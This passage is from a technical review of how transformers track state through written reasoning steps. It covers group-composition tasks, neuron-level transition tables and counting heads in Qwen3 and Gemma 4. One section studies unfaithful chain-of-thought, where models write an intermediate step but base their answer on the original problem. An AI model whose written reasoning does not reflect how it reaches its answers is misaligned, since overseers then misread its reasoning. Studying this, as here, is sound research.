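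Transformers can still learn the task for limited lengths. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to give the arrangement after every input without reading back their earlier answers. Layer by layer, the models merged neighbouring inputs into rearrangements that covered longer runs of inputs. In the example, one layer could merge the first two swaps into "move the first object to the end", and a later layer could merge this with the third swap.

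To identify the method, Li and colleagues changed the first input and then restored the original internal vectors for a stretch of positions at one layer. The stretch they need to restore should roughly double with each layer if the network merges inputs, but grow by only one position per layer if it updates one state at a time. They found the pattern expected from merging and no evidence of step-by-step updating. Some models also used the parity of the swaps to rule out half of the arrangements before merging, and this variant was sometimes less reliable on long sequences.

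Writing out each step removes most of the difference between groups. For any group of 60 elements, F is a table with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries, and the model has to look up one entry per step.

### Neurons for the next state

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares three groups of 60 elements. One is addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. Another, A4 × Z5, combines the even rearrangements of four objects with addition modulo 5, so order matters but the group is solvable. The third is A5. A GPT-2-style transformer that wrote its steps learned all three almost perfectly, even on sequences 100 times as long as its number of layers. Without written steps, transformers failed on longer sequences even for A4 × Z5, although in theory a fixed number of layers is enough for that group.

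The researchers also tested whether the model relied on familiar patterns in the inputs. They divided the elements of each group into subsets, such as the rearrangements in A5 that cycle three objects and those that cycle five. Each training sequence used only one subset, while the test sequences mixed them. The model still solved all three groups. A model that applies F to one state and one input at a time should be able to do this, because each individual update already appeared in training.

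To find where the model does this, Zhang and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different sequence that led to a different state, and measured how much the probabilities of the two states changed. For A5, replacements had the largest effect in the first MLP at the position of x_t and in the late MLPs at the position of s_{t-1}. The first MLP mainly strengthened the representation of the input, and the late MLPs computed the next state.

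An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ_j f(x · k_j) v_j

where f is a nonlinear function. Neuron j becomes active when the vector x matches k_j, and it then adds v_j to the residual stream. Passing v_j through the final linear map shows which states the neuron makes more likely. The last of the 12 MLPs accounted for 72 percent of the increase in the correct state's score before the softmax.

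Each state results from 60 of the 3,600 combinations of previous state and input. In addition modulo 60, for example, 5 comes from 0 + 5, 1 + 4 and 58 other sums. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each neuron corresponded to one such set of combinations. For each combination, they multiplied the neuron's activity by its effect on the score of the resulting state, and then took the 60 combinations with the highest products. If at least 12 of these led to the same state, they assigned the neuron to that state.

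This worked for 90.0 percent of neurons in the last MLP, 79.6 percent in the one before it and 38.7 percent in the one before that. For 15.5 percent of neurons in the last MLP, all 60 combinations led to the same state. Zhang and colleagues compare these matches with a chance level of one combination in 60, which is too low. A neuron has the same effect on a state's score whichever combination produced the state, so combinations with the same result already tend to have similar products. Even a neuron that was equally active for all 3,600 combinations would get a perfect match.

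Ranking the neurons by activity alone gives better evidence. Of the most active neurons at a given step, 79.7 percent were assigned to the correct next state, but these were only 25.3 percent of all the neurons assigned to that state. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses partly different neurons for the same state at different steps.

They also compared the sets of active neurons directly. If N and N′ are the sets for two sequences, their overlap is

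|N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

If two sequences each activate 100 neurons and share 90 of them, their overlap is 90/110, or 0.82. Zhang and colleagues call this overlap "compression" when the two sequences lead to the same state. For sequences that lead to different states, they subtract the overlap from one and call the result "distinction".

Both averages were close to 1 at every step, in all three groups and in a model about six times as large. A high distinction score is unsurprising in the last MLP, because the network is about to choose among 60 answers. The compression score is more informative, because it shows that, for a given result, the active neurons barely depend on which state and input produced it. The model has therefore finished applying F by this point, as expected if its neurons implement a finite automaton's transition table.

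### What attention still has to do

Attention still has to bring x_t to the position that holds s_{t-1}, yet replacing the output of any single head had little effect on the answer. Most likely, several heads carry the same input, so the model can do without any one of them. Replacing these heads together would test this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so.

The researchers blocked the path from x_t to the current position. Before the block, a simple classifier could identify x_t from the vector at the current position with more than 90 percent accuracy in the middle and later layers (except the last, which mostly represents the next state). With the path blocked, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The model evidently fetches the input directly from the input's own position. However, this test measured what the vector contained, not whether the model's answer changed.

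In longer sequences, some heads also attend to the colon between the inputs and the states, which serves as the end-of-input token. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model collects information about all the inputs at the colon and that other heads then pick out the input they need. In an iteration head, the model would instead use the colon's position to locate x_t, which GPT-2's learned position vectors make possible. Blocking the path from x_t would have the same effect in both cases, but moving the colon's position vector, as in the test suggested earlier for parity, could distinguish them.

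### Wrong states, skipped steps and longer sequences

Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the written states with wrong ones to check that the model also uses the states it has written. Changing earlier states made almost no difference, but changing s_{t-1} cut the accuracy of the next state to 1.7 percent, about one in 60. This is more direct evidence than Cabannes and colleagues had from forcing attention patterns. It would be stronger if Zhang and colleagues had reported whether the model wrote exactly the state that F gives for the altered one.

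Training on sequences with a wrong s_{t-1} raised that accuracy to 89.6 percent. The model still represented the wrong state until its last layer. There it attended to the position of s_{t-2}, where it had computed the correct s_{t-1} one step earlier. Blocking this attention cut a classifier's accuracy on the next state from over 90 percent to nearly zero, but changed little in a model trained without errors. Attention in the model trained with errors therefore fetches an earlier result, unlike in an iteration head.

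Zhang and colleagues also trained models on sequences that omitted some intermediate states. At a single position, classifiers could then find the next three states, each in later layers than the one before. Suppressing the representation of the next state also removed the one after it. The model therefore applied F several times in succession within one prediction instead of computing the later state directly. This requires more layers, and attention has to fetch more than one input.

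Longer sequences were a harder problem. For this test the researchers removed the position vectors, which often helps transformers with unfamiliar lengths, and trained on up to 20 inputs. The table shows the share of sequences in which every state was correct, alongside results for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network:

| Inputs | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
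| Transformer with written steps | 99.0% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 52.7% | 24.0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On sequences longer than any in training, the transformer increasingly activated neurons for the wrong states. The neurons may have failed on unfamiliar steps, or attention may have given them the wrong input. Attention is the more likely cause because the rule is the same at every step, but Zhang and colleagues did not check which inputs the heads fetched in these cases.

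### When the lookup extends to longer problems

The inputs in those sequences have no labels, so the model has to find each one by its position. Huang and colleagues used clauses that name their variables, such as "c = g(b)", so their one-layer transformer can find both the operation and the current state by name. When they shuffled the input clauses after training, attention followed the names to their new positions.

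Even with names, the lookup extended much further on some tasks than on others. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to what the states record. If the model writes the whole arrangement of three objects, only one rearrangement leads from BAC to BCA. If it writes only the place of object A, the states in the earlier example are 2, 3 and 3. Two of the six rearrangements move an object from place 2 to place 3, one by swapping the objects in those two places and the other by rotating all three objects. With five objects, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move an object from one given place to another.

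A group action is simply transitive if, for any two states, exactly one group element takes the first to the second. Huang and colleagues compare this case with symmetry actions, in which each input can be any rearrangement of a set of objects and the state is the position of one of them.

In the proofs, gradient descent first trains the MLP on one-step problems while attention stays evenly spread, then trains attention on two-step problems while the MLP stays fixed. For example, in addition modulo 6, a starting state of 2 and the inputs +3 and +1 give the states 5 and 0. At the first step, the head attends equally to both inputs and the starting state, so the MLP supports 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 1 = 3 equally. More attention to the starting state would strengthen both answers, so the gradient mainly raises attention to the correct input, +3.

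At the second step, the model has to distinguish the correct answer, 5 + 1 = 0, from 2 + 1 = 3, which uses the old state. More attention to the current state now helps. By the end of training, the model splits nearly all its attention about evenly between the current state and the next input.

For simply transitive actions, the share of attention that goes elsewhere falls to about 1/d^c or less, where d is the size of the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. This matters because longer problems contain more irrelevant clauses, each of which takes a little attention. In a two-step problem, the model makes its last prediction with two irrelevant clauses in view. In a problem with 160 steps, there are 318. Suppose the softmax gives the same small weight to each irrelevant clause:

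| Attention lost with 2 irrelevant clauses | Attention lost with 318 irrelevant clauses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 62% |
| 0.01% | 1.6% |

A model with either amount of loss could solve the short problems, but only a model with the second amount could be expected to solve the long ones. Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained on one-step and two-step problems with simply transitive actions can solve problems with up to about d^c steps.

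With symmetry actions, training concentrates attention less because a wrong input can still move the object to the correct place. With five objects, this happens about one time in five. Attending to that input then does no harm, so training can reach a very low error while a small but fixed share of the model's attention still goes to wrong inputs. Huang and colleagues can therefore guarantee success only up to twice the training length.

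Their experiments fit this account. They trained one-layer transformers with two heads on five-step problems and had them write all the steps on their own. The model was nearly perfect up to 160 steps on addition modulo 6, but when tracking one of five objects, it failed on problems only slightly longer than those in training. In longer problems, attention to the correct input also weakened at later steps when tracking objects, but stayed fairly steady for addition.

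But the two tasks differ in their numbers of inputs and states as well as in the kind of action. Addition modulo 6 has six inputs and six states, while tracking one of five objects has 120 inputs and five states. A fairer comparison would use the same 120 rearrangements in both tasks, with the model writing the whole arrangement in one and the place of one object in the other. Attention to the current state showed the opposite pattern and was steadier for the five objects than for addition. Huang and colleagues conjecture that finding the right input matters more, but they don't test this by changing the attention.

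### Doubling the length with the model's own steps

A model that solves problems twice as long as its training examples can produce correct training examples of that length. To extend the range for symmetry actions, Huang and colleagues have the model write the steps for these longer problems, choosing its most likely answer each time, and then train it on those steps.

Doubling the length at most doubles the share of attention lost to irrelevant clauses. If that share is small enough, the model's own steps are still correct. Training on the longer problems then reduces the share again, so the length can be doubled again. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of stages needed to reach the maximum length grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The format sets this maximum because every step needs a new variable name.

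In the experiment on five objects, three rounds raised the training length from 5 steps to 10, then 20, then 40. The final model was nearly perfect up to 160 steps, the same range as the addition model. The method depends on the model being right at each new length, because nothing else checks the steps it learns from.

These results also prove that a one-layer transformer that writes its steps can learn, by gradient descent, a problem as hard as any in NC¹. Earlier proofs of this kind, including those for k-parity, covered problems that a fixed-depth transformer can in principle solve without written steps. However, the proof uses a much simplified network in which training can change only the parts of the attention weights that match variable names.

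### Whether attention or the rule comes first

Huang and colleagues trained the MLP before attention. In *Learning Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought State Tracking in a Solvable Transformer Model*, Forner, Kühn and colleagues (2026) trained both at the same time and derived equations for their progress. Their model also tracks one object, among 32 places, with 32 possible rearrangements and ten inputs per sequence.

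The previous state is at the current position and goes straight to a simplified MLP. One head fetches the input, which is always ten places back, so rotary position encodings are enough to find it. The MLP stores a separate 32 × 32 matrix for each rearrangement. If the head splits its attention over several inputs, the MLP applies a weighted mixture of their matrices to the state.

Three numbers describe the network's progress. A is the average attention on the correct input, which starts at 1/10. R measures how closely each matrix matches its own rearrangement, and S measures how much it resembles the others. R and S both start at about 0. Apart from constant factors, they change at these rates:

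A: g · A(1 − A)(R − S)

R: g · (A + (1 − A)/32)

S: g · (1 − A)/32

Here g is roughly the probability that the network still gives to wrong answers, so learning slows as the answers improve.

At the start, R and S are equal, so attention doesn't change, because finding the correct input can't help until the matrices distinguish one rearrangement from another. The matrices can still learn, because even evenly spread attention gives the correct input a tenth of the weight. Each matrix learns a mixture of all the rearrangements but resembles its own rearrangement slightly more than the others, with R growing about 4.6 times as fast as S.

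Once R is larger than S, attention moves towards the correct input. This makes R grow faster, which pulls attention more strongly towards that input. As A approaches 1, S stops growing and each matrix learns only its own rearrangement.

Forner and colleagues trained 100 networks for 20,000 epochs. The equations closely matched the average of all three numbers. Attention stayed near its starting value for roughly the first 1,000 epochs and then rose quickly. Wen and colleagues' proof for k-parity has the same order.

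This is good evidence for the order of learning in a network where attention can only locate inputs and the MLP can only apply rearrangements, but it is less clear that the same order holds in a standard transformer. Forner and colleagues fixed what the head copies and let it attend only to the inputs, so the network never had to learn to ignore the written states. Every sequence had ten inputs, so the network did not have to learn to subtract positions either. An iteration head might form more slowly, or in a different order, because its second lookup depends on its first.

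The model also helps to explain why a long computation can seem to start working all at once. If a network gets each step right with probability ρ, and a wrong state leads back to the correct one only by chance, its accuracy on the final state is approximately

(31/32) · ((32ρ − 1)/31)^10 + 1/32

The tenth power turns steady progress on single steps into a steep rise at the end:

| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the final state |
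|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% |

In the trained networks, final accuracy stayed near 1/32 for a long time and then climbed sharply to 100 percent, slightly later than the equations predicted. The same effect could explain some of the steepness in Cabannes and colleagues' parity curves, especially at longer lengths, but not the flat stretches between the rises.

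## Noisy training steps: when a model stops using the result it wrote

A model can have its last result available without using it. In parity, for example, a network could compute each state by adding up the inputs from the start instead of using the states it has written.

### Changing a written result

Researchers can test whether a model uses a written result by changing that result and letting the model continue, as Zhang and colleagues did with groups. For the parity inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, suppose a researcher changes the second state from 1 to 0. A model that updates the written state then writes 1 as the third state, while a model that adds up the inputs still writes 0.

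*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies this test to pretrained models. It corrupts one step and removes all the later ones, because they could give the model the correct result. Erasing the steps altogether is less informative, because a drop in accuracy shows only that the model needed something in them, not necessarily a particular value. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Shan, Hu and colleagues erased the steps for a Qwen model, and its accuracy at counting fell from 97 to 1 percent.

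If there are more than two possible states, the researcher also has to check that the new answer is the one the altered result implies, because a model that is merely disrupted by the alteration will change its answer too.

### Modular arithmetic with two kinds of noise

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on a task with one intermediate result. Each problem is a multiplication followed by an addition or subtraction, modulo 97. The model writes the expression again with the product filled in, and then the answer:

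2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because 18 − 19 is −1, which equals 96 modulo 97. The model predicts this answer at the second arrow, so attention has to bring in information from earlier positions.

The researchers added two kinds of noise to the training data. They replaced one of the factors in the problem or the product in the written step with a random number, but always kept the original answer:

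| Training example | Answer implied by the problem | Answer implied by the written step | Answer in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Problem noise: 5 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 | 26 | 96 | 96 |
| Step noise: 2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 | 96 | 21 | 96 |

A model can predict the answer better from the written step when the training problems are noisy, and better from the problem when the written steps are noisy. Wang and colleagues call it stepwise reasoning when the answer depends only on the written step, and skip-step reasoning when the model still writes the step but its answer depends only on the problem.

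The standard network had three layers with two heads each and rotary position embeddings. The researchers trained it on two million examples for 62,500 updates, with problem noise between 1 and 50 percent and step noise between 0.1 and 90 percent. They then replaced the written product with a random number in 1,000 test problems and counted how often the model's most likely answer stayed the same. The answer should almost never stay the same under stepwise reasoning and always stay the same under skip-step reasoning. Without intervening, they also measured how often the model reached the right answer after writing a wrong step.

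### Faithful steps below a critical noise level

At each level of problem noise, both measures stayed close to zero until step noise passed a critical level, then rose sharply. Below that critical level, the written step determined the answer, which Wang and colleagues call faithful reasoning. Above it, the models increasingly produced answers without using the step they had written.

In clean data, the problem and the written step always imply the same answer, so a model could reach zero error by using either, but the trained model relied on the written step. Models still did so when step noise was slightly higher than problem noise, even though the problem was then more accurate.

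The critical level depends on the training run as well as the data. Wang and colleagues measured it at the end of training, and longer training tended to push models towards skipping the step. When they repeated the training with three random seeds, the changes happened at different times, and the models sometimes ended up using different methods.

### The simpler rule

Wang and colleagues suggest that models prefer the written step because training favours the simpler of two rules if both are about equally accurate. It takes one operation to get the answer from the written step and two to get it from the problem.

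The researchers tested this with longer problems of the form (a + b) × c − d, in which the written step replaces two operations at once. On these problems, models tolerated more step noise before they began to skip the written step. This supports the explanation, but the researchers also changed the modulus to 29 for the longer problems and do not say whether the shorter ones in the comparison used the same modulus.

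Another test swapped the two expressions, so that the model saw 18 − 19 first and then wrote an expression such as 2 × 9 − 19 before the answer. With clean data, the answer still depended on 18 − 19, even though the longer expression was now closer to the answer. The model therefore favors the simpler expression rather than the most recent one, and in this order that means it doesn't use the step it wrote.

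### From using the step to skipping it

A single model can go through several ways of reasoning during training. With 1 percent problem noise and 10 percent step noise, Wang and colleagues found four phases:

| Phase | How the model predicts the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format | It learns where the operators and arrows go, within about 1,000 updates | Low |
| Stepwise | It uses the written step | About 90% |
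| Mixed | It compares the written step with the problem | About 90% |
| Skip-step | It uses the problem | About 99% |

The accuracies reflect the noise in the training data, where the written step is correct in 90 percent of examples and the problem is correct in 99 percent. In the mixed phase, the model gives a confident answer if the two agree. If they disagree, it spreads its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Spreading the probability lowers the training loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. The average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, rises for a while and then falls.

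Other noise levels led to different outcomes. With 10 percent problem noise and 1 percent step noise, the model ended up reasoning step by step, but with 10 percent of each, it was still in the mixed phase when training ended.

When the problem and the step disagree, each implies the right answer about 47 percent of the time, so the model should split nearly all its probability between those two answers rather than spread it evenly across all possible answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training got stuck at a local minimum or a saddle point, where the loss is flat but could still be lower.

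The rise in entropy also depends on the size of the model. Between 5,000 and 10,000 updates, a five-layer transformer switched to skipping the step without that rise. The rise returned when the researchers made the task harder by increasing the modulus to 113.

### Accuracy can hide the change

Other studies of noisy steps have focused on accuracy. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025), a two-layer transformer learned to combine two facts, such as where a person works and where that company is based. Wrong second steps had little effect on its accuracy if they appeared in less than 20 percent of the training examples, while errors in both steps did much more harm. Noise in the second step mainly affected the model's circuit for that step. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that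 the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, also held up when 5 to 20 percent of its training steps were corrupted.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model still uses its written steps. In the four-phase experiment, accuracy rose from 90 to 99 percent as the model stopped using its written step.

### Does the model detect the disagreement?

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network for signs that it detects inconsistent steps. They compared examples in which the written step matched the problem with examples in which it didn't. They measured the difference in the largest entry of the last layer's output at the position where the model predicts the answer, and the overall difference in that layer's attention scores. Both differences rose sharply around the mixed phase and later fell.

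The researchers describe this as implicit self-verification. The predictions are better evidence for it than the internal measures, because a model that becomes uncertain only when two sources disagree must somehow compare them. The first internal measure adds little, since the last layer's output determines the prediction and has to differ if the prediction does. Wang and colleagues did not alter these internal features to see whether the uncertainty disappeared, so it is unclear how the network makes the comparison.

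### When the written result doesn't matter

Changing a written result is informative only if the change affects the correct answer. In polynomial iteration, for example, an input of 0 resets the state, so even a model that always uses its previous state would write the same next result after the change.

This problem affects another experiment by Wang and colleagues. They used expressions such as (a − b) × c modulo 38, for which the model writes d × c before the answer, and singled out those where c is 0, 2 or 19. They regard these values as shortcuts because an answer of 0 becomes more likely. Changing d had less effect in these cases than across the full test set, and the researchers concluded that shortcuts encourage models to skip the step.

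However, a model that always worked step by step would also show a difference. If c is 0, the answer is always 0, and if c is 19, the answer depends only on whether d is odd or even. If the three shortcut values were equally common, such a model would keep its answer in about 52 percent of tests, compared with about 8 percent over all values of c. The experiment would be more convincing if it included only changes to d that alter the correct answer.

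### Right answers before right steps

A model's answers and written steps can disagree even when the training data has no noise. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on clean data and found that the models learned to produce correct answers before fully correct solutions.

In their comparison task, the model has to name the person or thing with the highest or lowest value of some attribute. Asked who is tallest of Alice, Bob and Chloe, it first writes their heights, 65, 72 and 68, and then "Bob". In a sorting task, it writes the values and then lists the names in order. The model had seen every individual value in training, but the test questions used names that had not appeared in any training question.

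Pengmei and colleagues measured the share of responses that had a correct final answer but incorrect steps. This share was near zero at first, rose as the model began to find correct answers, and fell back to near zero late in training. When there were more items to compare or sort, the share was larger and fell back later.

The researchers also estimated how many updates each model needed to reach half its final accuracy. With the smallest set of training questions, finding the highest of three values took about 16,000 updates with written steps and about 120,000 without them. Sorting with written steps took about 86,000 updates for three items and 200,000 for five.

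Pengmei and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the model finds shortcuts to the answer before it learns to follow its steps. But a correct answer after a wrong step can still depend on that step. If the model writes 66 for Alice's height instead of 65, its steps are wrong, but they still make Bob the tallest. More items mean more chances for such harmless mistakes. In the sorting task, the measure also gives partial credit for the final order but none for a partly correct response, which widens the gap even when every written value is right.

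The researchers could have tested their interpretation by changing Bob's height in the written steps to 60 and checking whether the answer became Chloe. They report no such test, so the early phase is weaker evidence that a model ignores its steps than the results on noisy data are.

The two papers also give different advice on how long to train. Pengmei and colleagues recommend longer training to make steps and answers agree, while Wang and colleagues warn that it can make models skip their steps. Both could be right, because ignoring the written steps improves accuracy only if the training steps are less reliable than the problem.

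### Reading a result without following it

Neither group examined individual attention heads. Wang and colleagues' attention measure combines all the scores in the last layer. Pengmei and colleagues replaced the vector at one position and layer at a time with one from an altered question. This shows which positions and layers the answer depends on, but not which head moves the information.

It is therefore unclear what happens to attention when a model starts skipping its written step. The heads may stop attending to the written product, or they may keep fetching it while later parts of the network ignore it. The mixed phase shows that a model can read a result without basing its answer on it. The model must use the product to detect a disagreement, but when it finds one, it does not give the answer that the product implies. An attention map from this phase might show a head clearly attending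 to the product, and a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the product determines the answer.

Cabannes and colleagues studied the iteration head with attention maps and also by blocking the attention to x_t. But attention maps can't show whether the network uses s_{t-1}, because no head has to fetch it. A more direct experiment on models trained on noisy steps would change the written product in each phase, record which heads attend to it, and then block those heads to see whether the change still affects the answer.

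## Counting records in Qwen3, Gemma 4 and small transformers

Most of the networks described so far learned to iterate from data built for that purpose. Shan and colleagues instead studied general-purpose language models and found heads that fetch one input for each written step, much like the second head in an iteration head.

### The counting task

The researchers inserted 1 to 20 records into essays by Paul Graham. Each record was a sentence about a different city, such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." The model had to report how many records the passage contained. In the notation for iterative tasks, x_t is the t-th record, s_t is the number of records found so far, and F adds one. Adding one is easy, but the model has to find each record among thousands of irrelevant words.

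The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning, which usually listed the records one by one. When the models answered directly, median accuracy across 12 models on 1,000-token passages fell from 100 percent for three records to 30 percent for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

To explain the difference, Shan and colleagues looked inside two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Gemma-4-E4B from Google. Both can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. The researchers also tried two variants of the task. In one, the passage mixed city records with flower records and the model had to count only one kind. In the other, it had to name the k-th record. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

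| Task | Qwen, direct | Qwen, reasoning | Gemma, direct | Gemma, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all records | 45.3 | 96.5 | 29.2 | 79.4 |
| Count one kind of record | 32.3 | 96.0 | 30.3 | 61.7 |
| Name the k-th record | 13.0 | 97.7 | 26.3 | 78.0 |

Reasoning can also fail, because one missed record makes the total wrong. The risk grows with the number of steps, as it does for long parity answers. If each lookup fails independently with probability γ, the model counts N records correctly with probability (1 − γ)^N.

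This formula, with a small allowance for failures unrelated to the count, predicted the median accuracies well, but the researchers fitted it to final answers and did not measure how often individual lookups failed. Some failures in long passages have a different cause. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, the larger Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 cases without reasoning but only 14 of 30 with it. In 12 of the 30 cases with reasoning, it reached its token limit before answering, often because it kept repeating phrases.

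### The targeted retrieval score

When a model answers directly, some of its heads spread their attention over all the records at once, which Shan and colleagues call broad retrieval. Switching off 32 such heads in Qwen changed its answer by an average of 54.5 percent of the true count, compared with 4.0 percent for random heads from the same layers. For six heads in Gemma, the figures were 24.7 and 6.0 percent.

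When a model lists the records, other heads attend mainly to the record it is about to write. These are the targeted retrieval heads. To find them, the researchers gave each head h a score:

T_h(q_k, S_k) = Σ A_h(q_k, s), summed over every token s in S_k

Here q_k is the position just before the model writes item k of its list, S_k is the set of tokens that make up record k in the prompt, and A_h is the head's attention weight. The score is the fraction of the head's attention that goes to the next record. Suppose a passage has three records and a head divides its attention like this:

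| About to write | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Other text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Item 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Item 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The average score is 0.50. The peakiness score used for iteration heads would be one third, because the correct record gets more than half of the attention in only one row. The head seems more focused if we count only attention to records. In the last row, the third record gets 0.45 of the 0.50 that goes to records, or 90 percent.

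The researchers' attention maps show these relative shares. In their main example, just before the third item, the next record received 92 percent of the attention that a head in layer 25 of Qwen gave to records. The share was 89 percent before the fourth item and 90 percent before the fifth. The map can't show how much of the head's total attention went to the next record.

Shan and colleagues selected 128 of Qwen's 1,152 heads for further tests. Most of Gemma's layers attend only to nearby text, so they considered only the 56 heads that can attend to the whole passage and selected six. They used one set of prompts to choose the heads and another to test them.

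### Switching off the targeted heads

The researchers switched off the selected heads just before a model wrote the last record in its list, and kept them off until the end of the answer. For comparison, they switched off the same number of random heads in the same layers. The table shows how many percentage points the failure rate rose:

| Failure | Qwen, selected heads | Qwen, random heads | Gemma, selected heads | Gemma, random heads |
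|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong next record | 60 | 10 | 80 | 6.7 |
| Wrong final count | 100 | 36.7 | 100 | 56.7 |

Each model had only ten test cases. Qwen wrote the correct next record in all ten before the intervention and in four afterwards, while Gemma went from eight to none. The final counts are weaker evidence that these heads have a special role, because turning off random heads also did a lot of damage. The heads also stayed off for the rest of the answer, so turning them off could have affected the count in ways other than through the lookup.

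Turning off only the 64 highest-scoring Qwen heads made all the final counts wrong, although the model still wrote the correct next record at least nine times out of ten. With 64 random heads off, 86.7 percent of the counts were right. After the last record, the model only had to stop listing and give the total, so some of the selected heads probably also help with one of these steps.

The variants of the task give better evidence about the lookup, with 79 to 94 test cases for each model and task. When naming the k-th record, Qwen wrote the correct next record in its list 10.9 percent of the time with 128 selected heads off, compared with 98.1 percent with random heads off. When counting one kind of record, it did so 16.5 percent of the time with the selected heads off and 91.3 percent with random heads off. With eight selected heads off, Gemma was right 44.7 percent of the time on the naming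 task and 17.6 percent on the counting task, compared with 87.9 and 53.6 percent with random heads off.

In the original task, switching off a single head in Gemma meant it got the next record right in only one of ten cases. Qwen kept finding the next record with 64 heads off. A plausible reason is that when the researchers switched off a few of Qwen's heads, others in later layers attended more strongly to the next record. They noticed this by inspection and did not test whether those heads made up for the loss.

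### Moving the model to another place in the list

To find the next record, a model has to keep track of how far it has got. Shan and colleagues call the hidden states, or residual stream vectors, that represent this progress "counter states". To test whether these states guide the next lookup, they moved the states from one place in a list to another.

The researchers used only unnumbered lists, because the model could have read its place from written numbers. For Qwen, they selected reasoning in which the model had not numbered the records. They told Gemma to start each line with the word "FOUND" and not to number anything.

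Suppose a model has listed three of ten records. At one layer in the middle of the network, the researchers replace the hidden states of the third item with those of the fourth item, taken from a later point in the same list. The text stays the same, and without the replacement the model would write the fourth record next. If the model uses these states to track its place in the list, it should skip the fourth record and write the fifth.

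The researchers tried this at three places in each of ten lists. Qwen continued from the later place in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. When an item received a copy of its own states, which should change nothing, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma did so twice. After a successful skip, Qwen wrote the correct following record in all 24 cases and Gemma in 20 of 21, so the models usually stayed at their new place.

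Moving states the other way made Qwen repeat the last record in 29 of 30 trials and Gemma in 22 of 30. Gemma then usually continued from the earlier place, writing the correct next record in 18 of 22 cases, but Qwen did so in only 5 of 29. Shan and colleagues suggest that writing a record twice may lead Qwen to check its list or start again. With plain bullet lists and its reasoning mode off, Qwen continued correctly in 22 of 29 cases.

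### A count or the name of the last city?

The transplanted states affect which record comes next, but they might not contain a count. Shan and colleagues point out that the states carry the content of the record as well as the model's progress. If the fourth record is about Lima, its states also represent Lima. A head could find Lima in the passage and move on to the next record without any information about how many records came before.

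Replacing the states of the whole item worked better than replacing only its last token or last four tokens. If the last token held a complete count, replacing that token alone should have been enough. The result fits the idea that the city's name matters, although a larger replacement also disturbs the network more.

Transplanting a state between two passages with different cities would help distinguish the two explanations. If the state of the fourth item in one passage made the model write the fifth record of the other, the city's name could not be the reason. The researchers report no such test for list items.

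The researchers checked whether a simple classifier could read the number of listed records from the hidden states. The classifier averages the states for each number from 1 to 10 and assigns a new state to the nearest average. On unnumbered lists it was right 70 percent of the time for Qwen and 48 percent for Gemma, compared with 10 percent by chance. The city names can't explain this, because the researchers drew them at random for each passage. But the count rises with position in the text, so the classifier may have used position instead.

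A classifier was most accurate, at 98 percent, on Qwen lists with a number before every item. When the model did not reason, a classifier reading the running count from the records in the passage was right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy for Qwen was 58.9 percent in a broader sample of reasoning that included lists in other formats, so much of the difference between 98 and 46 percent may come from the written numbers and the regular format.

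### Where the final count comes from

Shan and colleagues also tested what the models use when they give the total. They kept the finished text but set the hidden states to zero, either for the records in the prompt or for the whole written trace. The table shows the percentage of correct counts for the models' own reasoning and for bullet lists without numbers:

| Trace | Model | Nothing erased | Prompt records erased | Trace erased |
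|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning | Qwen | 97 | 97 | 1 |
| Own reasoning | Gemma | 70 | 70 | 15 |
| Unnumbered bullets | Qwen | 100 | 91 | 12 |
| Unnumbered bullets | Gemma | 79 | 62 | 30 |

In the first two rows, the models no longer needed the original records once they had written their reasoning. But much of this reasoning contained numbers, so a model could often get the total from the last number in its list.

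The bullet lists had no numbers to copy, yet Qwen got every total right, so it must have worked out the count internally. Erasing the prompt records now did some harm, so the list was no longer the only source, though both models still depended mainly on it.

This doesn't show whether the models update a count with each bullet or count the finished list when they reach the answer. Both methods could give the same total, and erasing the whole list would disrupt both. The researchers could have told them apart by moving the states of one bullet forward and checking whether the total changed even when the list did not.

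### Learning to list and count from scratch

Shan and colleagues also trained two small transformers from scratch, each with four layers and eight heads per layer. Each input named three target characters, followed by 256 shuffled characters of text from Shakespeare. Each network had to count the targets' occurrences, which ranged from 1 to 10. One gave the count directly, while the other first listed the occurrences in order, unnumbered, with a separator before each.

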